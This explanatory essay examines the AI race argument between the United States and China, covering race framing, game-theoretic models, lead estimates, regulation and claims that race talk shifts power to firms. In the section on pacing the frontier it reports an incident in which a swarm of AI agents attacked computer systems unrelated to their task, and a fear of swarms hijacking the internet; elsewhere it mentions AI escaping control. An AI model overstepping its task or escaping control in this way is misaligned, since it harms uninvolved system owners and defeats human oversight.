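# The AI Race Argument and Public Scrutiny of Who Governs AI

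## What the race framing and the inevitability argument say

The AI race argument is that a country should build and adopt artificial intelligence quickly because a rival state, usually China, will otherwise take the lead. American politicians and company executives have made this argument since about 2017, and other governments have their own versions. It usually combines two ideas. In the race framing, AI development is a contest between states that one side will win, so speed becomes the main measure of a policy. The inevitability argument is that AI will arrive whatever any one country decides, so a country that refuses or delays only gives the advantage to someone else. Critics dispute both ideas, and some also charge that the urgency hides a transfer of power and public money to a few firms.

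On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post with the text "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Scale AI labels and generates the data that other companies use to train AI models, and also works for the Department of Defense. The advertisement directed readers to a letter, *Win the AI War*, in which Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind American ones in 2023 but no longer were. He warned that the United States risked "falling and staying behind" if it stayed on its present course.

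Wang then asked the government to spend more on AI and to put most of the money into computing power and data. He also asked it to review the regulations that affect the AI workforce, plan for the cheapest energy in the world, and make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027. He wanted regulation sector by sector, with federal standards for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). He did not ask for an end to safety rules, but he told Albergotti that "safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

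### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning behind the advertisement looks like this:

1. A rival state is building advanced AI and will carry on whatever this country does.
2. Whoever leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Care costs speed: rules, reviews, testing and consultation slow a country down.
4. Therefore this country should build AI fast and adopt it fast.

People who make the race argument differ a good deal over the size of the prize. Some have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Others mean something closer to commercial and military strength. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Almost any sacrifice looks small if the prize is permanent dominance,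 but if it is market share and technical standards, a government can treat six months of testing as an ordinary drawback and weigh it against others.

The argument that caution slows AI development is most persuasive when the lead is small. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. By that estimate, a six-month review could use up most of the lead. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Holland Michel (2023) objected that this kind of reasoning assumes from the start that regulation and innovation are opposed, and uses the possibility that a competitor might get ahead as an argument for exempting a given venture from the rules.

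Even if the evidence supports every premise on the list, the conclusion does not quite follow, because anyone who accepts the premises must still show that haste is less dangerous than coming second. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions that would motivate a race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. Reasons for building AI quickly are also not necessarily reasons for adopting it quickly. The White House identified the bottleneck as slow uptake of AI by large, established organisations, especially in health care, and proposed a "try-first" culture as the remedy. But a hospital that waits a year before buying a diagnostic system does not obviously slow down a research laboratory. A defender of fast adoption needs a further reason, such as that sales pay for research, or that national strength comes from using AI more than from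 inventing it.

### Three claims that travel together

People who invoke the AI race often treat three claims as one: that somebody will develop AI, that their country must lead, and that a particular policy or contract is necessary.

A person can accept that AI is coming and still deny that their own country must lead in it. Most countries fly aircraft they neither designed nor built, and the spread of aviation does not show that each of them has to be first. The claim that a country must lead in AI also assumes that leading is feasible, that second place is much worse than first, and that the country would use the lead well. Justifying a particular contract further requires showing that it would lengthen the lead, that no cheaper measure would do as well, and that its other effects are worth bearing. The existence of Chinese models does not settle whether Wang is right to want every agency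 AI-ready by 2027.

Officials under Joe Biden and under Trump agreed that the United States had to beat China, but they disagreed about chips. The Biden administration imposed export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to deny China advanced chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have every incentive to make its own. For him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the framing from Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, describes both positions. If people who share the premise that America must lead can draw opposite policies from it, the premise does not make either policy necessary.

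### How the framing took hold

Accounts of the AI race usually start in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage". It aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. So the race vocabulary was not purely American. But much of the plan is about catching up, and the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also planned for AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025.

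American defence and technology circles noticed at once. According to Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the AI contest to the space race. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

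In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. The dangers they listed included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing its ambitions. Their distinction is still useful because talk of a race can change what governments do even where the race itself is doubtful. For example, a minister may drop a safety review because of a mistaken belief that a rival is racing.

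The vocabulary soon spread beyond the two powers. Holland Michel cites a 2020 review of eight Nordic strategy documents that found references to a "first-mover advantage" in almost all of them.

The Biden administration combined race framing with oversight. It imposed sweeping export controls on chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT was released a month later, according to Transformer, some key members of the administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The idea spread in policy circles that AGI was near, would come suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. (Transformer notes that its own main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped this policy.) The administration also issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October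 2023. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described Biden's approach as support for the industry with conditions attached, and said Trump had kept the support but rolled back the conditions.

Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks took the model as proof that the revocation was right. Democrats also invoked the race. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that, within days, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

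The fullest official statement followed on 23 July 2025. In the first sentence of the Action Plan's introduction, the White House declares the United States to be "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Two sentences later it adds that the country must win this race as it won the space race, and on an opening page Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan has three pillars:

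- Innovation: agencies are to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission is to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden it.
- Infrastructure: faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply.
- Diplomacy and security: sales of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of export controls.

The government's *AI Action Plan* includes recommendations on evaluations, biosecurity and research into how models work, as well as on deregulation. These recommendations don't change any law by themselves, but the plan's web page lists three executive orders of the same date, including one to speed up federal permits for data centres.

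By 2026 the United States and China were both competing and negotiating over AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties backed keeping America's lead at a congressional hearing in June. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology from Cambridge, collects objections to the race metaphor. In it Verity Harding, former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI has no finish line. In extracts printed in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says that since nobody knows where the race ends, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

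### Is technology something that happens to people?

The inevitability argument resembles an older view, technological determinism, in which technology "develops as the sole result of an internal dynamic" and then moulds society to fit it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, who described the view in these words, called it naive and argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technologies embody political choices. One of his cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onward. It cut the cost of harvesting by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated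 32,000 jobs. Nobody plotted this outcome, but public research had favoured large farm businesses for decades.

Winner distinguished the choice of whether to adopt a technology from later choices about its design. After a utility gets permission for a power line, for example, people can still dispute its route and towers. People have the most choice when a technology is first introduced, and less once they have invested in it and grown used to it. Winner therefore compared innovations to "legislative acts" and thought they deserved the same attention. He thought some technologies are inflexible, and argued that the atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any government. But he also noticed that claims of practical necessity easily crowd out other reasons, so that people who appeal to liberty or equality are told "that's no way to run a railroad".

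Unlike strict determinism, the race version of the inevitability argument does not require believing that technology has a momentum of its own, only that other people will choose to build it. This is a prediction about foreign governments and firms, which are watching this country as they decide. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports earlier research which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as an inevitable force, so each government could cite the other three as evidence.

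### Governance change and public scrutiny

Winner ended his essay by remarking that people often accept drastic changes to their lives for the sake of a new technology when they would resist similar changes argued for on political grounds.

A governance change is a change in who decides about AI, or who decides through AI. It can be a law, an order, a contract, a permit, or a public body's loss of authority. Suppose a housing officer ranks a town's applications for subsidised flats, and the council replaces her with a company's software. The company's engineers now decide what counts as need, and the council may have no right to see how they did it.

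Public scrutiny means the steps by which outsiders can examine and contest a decision: open meetings, disclosed records, comment periods, hearings, recorded votes, court review and reporting. When someone proposes a new supermarket, for example, the town posts a notice, puts the drawings on file, hears the neighbours and votes on the record, and an objector who loses can go to court. The council in the housing example could have done all or none of this before it signed the software contract.

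Public scrutiny can also be partial. The White House asked for public comments before writing the Action Plan and received more than 10,000, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. But it asked commenters to name the priority actions "needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". The public could therefore argue about how to reach a goal that officials had already chosen.

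## Whether competition with China makes rapid AI adoption unavoidable

Officials may have chosen the right goal even if they chose it before asking the public. People who want the United States to race have serious reasons, and the most serious ones concern military power.

### The case for racing

In 1991 a US-led coalition with guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors defeated Iraq's army, one of the largest in the world, in a ground war of about 100 hours. Advocates of racing expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to open a similar military gap within a few years. A state that had it could put millions of automated researchers to work on weapons. It might learn to find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that nuclear deterrence would no longer protect the rival. A dictatorship could also use the technology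 at home to watch every citizen and replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

The same people often want a lead for safety reasons. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to check that it can control a new system and still be ahead, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. They doubt that a treaty could secure that time instead, because both sides would be tempted to cheat if a few months of secret work could bring dominance.

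In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) adds a reason why second place might be permanent. He takes it from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which develops autonomous weapons and would profit from an arms build-up. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more of them. But better AI helps build the next AI, so in Brose's view the leader keeps improving faster than the follower, and a lost lead is "never recoverable".

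Self-improvement could widen the leader's advantage, but it wouldn't make that advantage permanent on its own. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If AI then speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the leader becomes 64 times as capable, because six doublings fit into six months. The follower still reaches every point on the path, six months late. So Brose is right that a short delay could come to matter far more than it does now. But for the follower never to catch up, something else has to hold it back, such as a shortage of chips or the leader's use of its temporary advantage.

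Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, fears a Chinese lead but also calls for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to accelerate AI research and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democracies, and ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

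Competition with China limits how far Amodei would slow AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

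Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but recent estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If companies slow down only by the length of that lead, they gain less than a year. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants both, and supports export controls alongside talks.

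### A two-state game

Game theory can make the disagreement more exact. In this game, two states, A and B, each choose to go fast or be careful. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or goes fast (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the race unavoidable usually have something like it in mind.

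The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that each state that goes fast imposes an expected loss L (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) on both states, for example because its AI systems might escape control and do damage across borders. Each state's expected loss from accidents is then L if one state goes fast and 2L if both do.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −L, B gets 4 − L |
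| **A goes fast** | A gets 4 − L, B gets −L | A gets 2 − 2L, B gets 2 − 2L |

Against a careful rival, A gets 4 − L by going fast and 3 by being careful, so speed is better only if L is below 1. Against a fast rival, A gets 2 − 2L by going fast and −L by being careful, so speed is better only if L is below 2. That leaves three situations:

- When L is below 1, going fast is always the better reply. If L is 0.5, both states go fast and end up with 1 each.
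- When L is between 1 and 2, the best reply is to copy the rival. Both-careful and both-fast are each stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone.
- When L is above 2, being careful is always better, even against a rival that goes fast.

In this game, competition makes racing unavoidable only if the expected damage from accidents is small, and nobody knows how large that damage is for real AI systems.

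In the middle range, each state's best choice depends on what it believes about the other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. By being careful, A gains L − 1 if B is also careful and loses 2 − L if B goes fast. Being careful is therefore the better choice when p(L − 1) is greater than (1 − p)(2 − L), which simplifies to p > 2 − L. With L at 1.25, A has to be more than 75 per cent sure that B will be careful, while with L at 1.75, anything above 25 per cent is enough. Amodei's evaluators could therefore matter internationally, because p goes up if outsiders can confirm that a company or a country is being careful.

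Brose's argument can be added to the game by assuming that a careful state facing a fast one ends up permanently dominated, and scoring that outcome −10 instead of 0, before accidents. Going fast against a fast rival is then better until L reaches 12. With L at 1.5, A needs to be about 95 per cent sure that B will be careful before it risks being careful itself, up from 50 per cent. Against a careful rival, care is still better once L is above 1. The fear of domination is therefore a good reason to race against a state that is already racing, but not to start a race. The exception is a state that wants to dominate others itself, for which the payoff of 4 for going fast against a careful rival should be higher.

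Each government also acts on its own estimate of L. In September 2026 China dismissed the latest warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), and its leaders seem to worry more about people using AI to cause social disorder than about AI escaping control. Suppose Beijing puts L at 0.5 and Washington puts it at 1.5. Beijing goes fast whatever Washington does, and Washington then does slightly better by going fast too (−1 instead of −1.5). An American promise of restraint would not change Beijing's choice, but evidence that convinced Beijing of the danger might. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recommended a similar approach. It urged both governments to use their September dialogue to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing how to moderate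 the speed of development.

### Leads, enmity and trust

Real governments have more than two options, can change their minds, and do not fully control their companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the race in more detail. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI turns out well equals the safety level it chose.

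Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. A safe victory is worth 1 to the follower, and the leader's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The follower will therefore cut its safety and win if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. To prevent that, the leader must keep s at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety can be at most 0.3, which means at least a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise that limit to 0.6.

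This gives some support to people who want a lead for the sake of safety, and just as much to people who want better relations with China. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, whereas in the two-state game it helps to know that the rival is careful. The two results are compatible, since inspectors may reduce the risk by confirming that a rival follows safe practices, even though spies may increase it by finding out exactly how good its models are.

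Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence promises its first owner a decisive military advantage, a state that thinks it is losing the race has a motive to attack before its rival finishes. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that kept control would have enough power to endanger democracy at home. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which corresponds to the range between 1 and 2 in the game. By this argument, a bigger prize also brings bigger losses, so an advocate of racing who raises the number for one must also raise the number for the other.

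Bauschard similarly argues that an overwhelming American lead could raise the risk of war, because Beijing might see "a closing window" where Washington sees a margin of safety. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, warning that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Some people who take the Chinese threat seriously conclude that an agreement is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless,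 he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. In the game, each state gets a payoff of 3 when both are careful. A deal that froze the present ranking would offer China less than that, and China could reasonably prefer the risks of having no deal.

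### How far ahead the United States is

By most accounts, the United States led China in AI in the autumn of 2026. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang puts the lead of American laboratories at six to nine months, the same figure David Sacks gave in June. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and says this gap is still widening. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

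American policy can change the length of the lead. A speaker in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, attributed much of the closeness between American and Chinese models to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The speaker thought the lead would be around 18 months without it. The speaker called the copied models "our models", so the estimate comes from an interested party. If it is roughly right, preventing distillation would add nine months or more to the lead, and companies could use that time for safety work.

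Chips matter at least as much. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that executives at Tencent and DeepSeek have both named the shortage of advanced chips as their biggest problem. Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls and competes with Chinese developers, describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company cites an analysis in which the Chinese chip maker Huawei reaches only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those figures compare two manufacturers, and Chinese laboratories have access to more computing power than Huawei supplies because they also smuggle in American chips or rent them abroad.

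China is far ahead in electricity. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. He used to think this capacity and China's many researchers would let China win the longer contest. He has changed his mind because Chinese chips are at least a decade from being competitive and Chinese founders have reason to fear their own government.

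All these figures measure a lead in models, and Bauschard asks why that lead should be the one that counts. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more factories that use AI. He thinks a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If Chinese systems could break into American weapons and American systems could neither detect nor repair the damage, the United States would be at a grave disadvantage, regardless of the general rankings. It is hard to know whether a nine-month lead in models gives a country anything like that advantage, and the estimates in months are not enough to tell.

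### What China is trying to do

China's official programmes suggest that its AI goals differ from those of the United States, although the race argument usually assumes they are the same. Brookings describes the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as efforts to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. The Chinese armed forces and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence, as their American counterparts do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on the industry. If a shortage of chips explains much of the difference, China might pursue the most powerful models as soon as it had enough chips.

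Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to distinguish race rhetoric from real races in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that Western claims of a Chinese sprint towards superintelligence went well beyond the evidence and could help to cause such a sprint. In the two-state game, this happens when each side lowers its estimate of p because of what the other side's politicians say.

His argument is more convincing about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. The government could quickly adopt these companies' aims. Wang adds that some Chinese researchers regard combining AI with robotics as a better route to general intelligence than the American focus on models. A Chinese focus on factories is therefore weaker evidence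 of modest ambitions than it looks.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's position before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using spy satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later accounts put the true number at about four, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

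Part of the mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union was building as many missiles as it could. People who infer from China's talent and power stations that it is racing to build superintelligence risk making the same mistake. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas in 1958 nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles. But outsiders can't test what a laboratory keeps to itself. The episode doesn't prove that the present alarm is false, but it is a reason to spend money on finding out whether it is, because a few good photographs changed the American estimate more than three years of argument had.

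### Whether rules cost the lead

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks the idea that countries have to give up safety rules to win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it depends on three assumptions:

- Durable lead: the speed gained by deregulating produces an advantage that lasts.
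- Low drag: removing rules makes innovation faster, because rules slow it down.
- Net strategic benefit: being faster makes the country more secure, even after counting the new dangers.

He thinks all three are false. He disputes that a lead would last, citing figures from Stanford's AI Index that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He also rejects the idea that rules slow innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. On security, he warns of AI-generated disinformation, easier access to biological weapons and, later, AI systems that nobody can control.

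His evidence has weak points. A two per cent gap on a test is hard to translate into months of lead or military power, because scores bunch together when most good models can answer most of the questions. Fast catching-up also weakens his case, because a Chinese company that can close a gap in thirteen months could also overtake an American company that stood still for that long. The gap in computing power has also widened since he wrote.

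Abiri's case on innovation is weaker still. He acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a carmaker with ten years to develop a cleaner engine is in a different position from a laboratory that has to delay a model by three months when its lead is six months. He also argues against the extreme view that every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Many people who talk about the race do not hold that view, and even Alexandr Wang's letter to Trump asked for federal testing standards.

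China offers more direct evidence. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for about four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A 2023 regulation requires Chinese companies to screen their training data, register models meant for the public, and test those models before release. The companies ask each model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power", and at least 90 per cent of its answers have to be acceptable.

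This disproves the simplest form of the race argument, in which a country that regulates AI must fall behind. It does not show that regulation has no drawbacks. By Sheehan's own account, the testing requirements delayed some Chinese models by several months and led some companies to give up generative AI for industrial applications. Nobody knows how well China would have done without these requirements. The regulation applied only to models for public use, so a company could keep training and experimenting while it waited for approval. A country that is behind can also copy published methods and distil other people's models, which a leader can't do.

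Sheehan thinks money, talent and computing power matter far more than regulation, and he doesn't claim that the rules helped China catch up. He credits American companies' money and computing power with restoring some of their advantage over the past year. He also gives some credit to the way China regulates. It issued narrow rules one at a time, left details to technical standards, and had its officials meet companies often enough to learn how the technology works. Most of these rules protect censorship, so at most their method is worth copying.

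Different rules would slow AI development by different amounts, and Lifland has tried to estimate the delay from particular measures. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, applying such a period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

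These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they use the right unit, which is time lost from the lead. A measure that shortens a six-to-nine-month lead by two months is a large but tolerable setback, and one that shortens it by two or three days has almost no effect. Someone who argues that a rule would mean losing the race should be able to say roughly how many weeks it would take off the lead and how long the lead is.

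### Harms that a country can reduce alone

Many people say that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that they are conflating different kinds of rules. He compares AI with air pollution. Nobody would have said "no Clean Air Act until China enacts one", because the Act protects Americans from pollution by American power plants, whatever China does. Similarly, American AI companies are already liable for libel and fraud, and it would be odd to suspend that liability until China imposes its own.

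Other harms depend on what a rival country does. If an AI system anywhere could help a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans would be exposed to a Chinese model with weak safeguards even if American rules were strict. Climate change is an intermediate case. A country that cuts its emissions gets cleaner air and slightly less warming even if no other country acts, but it can't stop the warming alone. Sunstein concludes that a federal AI commission would be reasonable if it protected against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. He warns that rules against AI-driven cyberattacks could backfire if they also held back AI that defends against such attacks.

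The two-state game can include domestic harm as a loss D that a state suffers at home if it goes fast. Against a careful rival, A now compares 4 − L − D with 3. Against a fast one, it compares 2 − 2L − D with −L. The thresholds stay at 1 and 2, but they apply to L + D. A government that expects enough damage at home therefore has a reason to be careful even if it thinks the danger to the rest of the world is small. Many domestic rules also don't slow AI development at all. For example, a court that holds a landlord liable for using discriminatory software does not reduce any laboratory's supply of chips.

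Matt Reardon, a reader who replied to Sunstein, objected that this leaves out the rules people are fighting over. Hardly anyone denies that some AI regulation is sensible, he argued, but people disagree about rules strong enough to protect against an existential catastrophe, and such rules would restrict the same work that might let one country take everything. Reardon is right about that part of the debate, and Sunstein's distinction does little to resolve it. But politicians also invoke China to oppose rules on much more ordinary subjects, and the distinction is enough to answer them there.

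### Building AI and using it

McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than who builds the best models, which has been the focus of most of the debate so far. If they are right, the case for rushing to superintelligence weakens and the case for adopting AI quickly looks stronger, especially since China is putting so much effort into adoption.

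One country's adoption of AI mostly doesn't come at another's expense. When a hospital in Shanghai starts using software that finds tumours earlier, its patients gain and nobody in Ohio loses anything. An Ohio hospital's reason to buy the software depends on whether it works, not on whether a Chinese hospital bought it. A late adopter can also learn from mistakes made elsewhere. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point to a country's economic growth each year for ten years. A country that starts a year late would be about half a percent poorer during that time than it would otherwise have been, which is a real cost but far less serious than permanent domination.

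Rivalry matters more in export industries, where a foreign competitor's lower costs can take away customers, and most of all in the armed forces. Bauschard has doubts about the race, but he accepts that if China builds better drones, the United States needs its own drones and defences against China's. He also points out that a better AI model does not by itself mine the minerals, build the factories or train the soldiers. Buying an unreliable targeting system early would not improve the military's position against China either.

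How quickly people adopt AI also depends on whether they trust it. Sheehan observes that many of the American proposals would simply let someone verify AI companies' claims about their products, and he expects this to increase public confidence and adoption. For example, a hospital board may well sign a contract for tumour software sooner if it can read an independent test than if it has only the vendor's claims.

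## The charge that race talk hides a transfer of power and money to firms

Since 2019 the AI Now Institute has charged that American technology companies and the defence establishment use talk of a race with China to win government support and fend off regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make this charge most fully in *Artificial Power*. They argue that race framing brings AI companies patronage from Washington and from other governments that want to stay competitive. They also argue that it protects the companies from regulation by making calls for accountability seem harmful to the national interest, and that it makes the companies, in the AI Now Institute's words, "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail".

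The transfer claim is that money and decision-making power move to particular firms while the public looks at China. It can be a claim about intentions, that companies deliberately use race talk to hide the transfer, or about effects, that race talk makes people less likely to notice or resist the transfer, whatever the speakers intend. Testing the claim about intentions would require knowing what executives privately believe, but anyone can check the claim about effects against laws, contracts and permits.

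### How a transfer would work

Public support can end up with large companies even when officials intend it for others. In 2021 a commission created by Congress warned that the concentration of AI in a few Silicon Valley firms threatened American competitiveness. One response was the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers around the country shared access to data and computing power. The AI Now Institute objected that the government would not build the computers itself and would have to rent them from the big technology companies. A programme meant to spread AI more widely would then pay the firms that already dominated it. The director of the Stanford institute that takes credit for the idea saw no problem with this, since commercial providers already spend huge sums on keeping their equipment up to date. Both may be right, because the plan could benefit both a university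 chemist who gets free computing time and the company that owns the machine.

The protection from regulation is harder to observe, because it depends on what politicians feel able to propose. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, finds that industry witnesses connected American values with lightly regulated AI, and that a number of senators then made the same connection. One speaker cautioned the Senate against adopting the regulations "that China has put in place". Transcripts cannot establish whether the witnesses persuaded the senators, and people who wanted rules also appealed to national pride. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who favours stricter regulation, spoke of the "American way of putting things in place".

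Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe another way racing could weaken scrutiny. States in a race have a reason to keep their AI work secret, and the public then has less information for debating the risks. This could happen even if no company wanted it.

The idea that AI companies have become too important to fail starts from their share of the stock market. According to AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail*, seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a collapse in AI would hurt the whole market. A government that has also declared AI a national priority would find it hard not to intervene. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* uses the phrase "too strategic to fail" and attributes the situation to government purchases, weak antitrust enforcement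 and AI investors who move into government posts.

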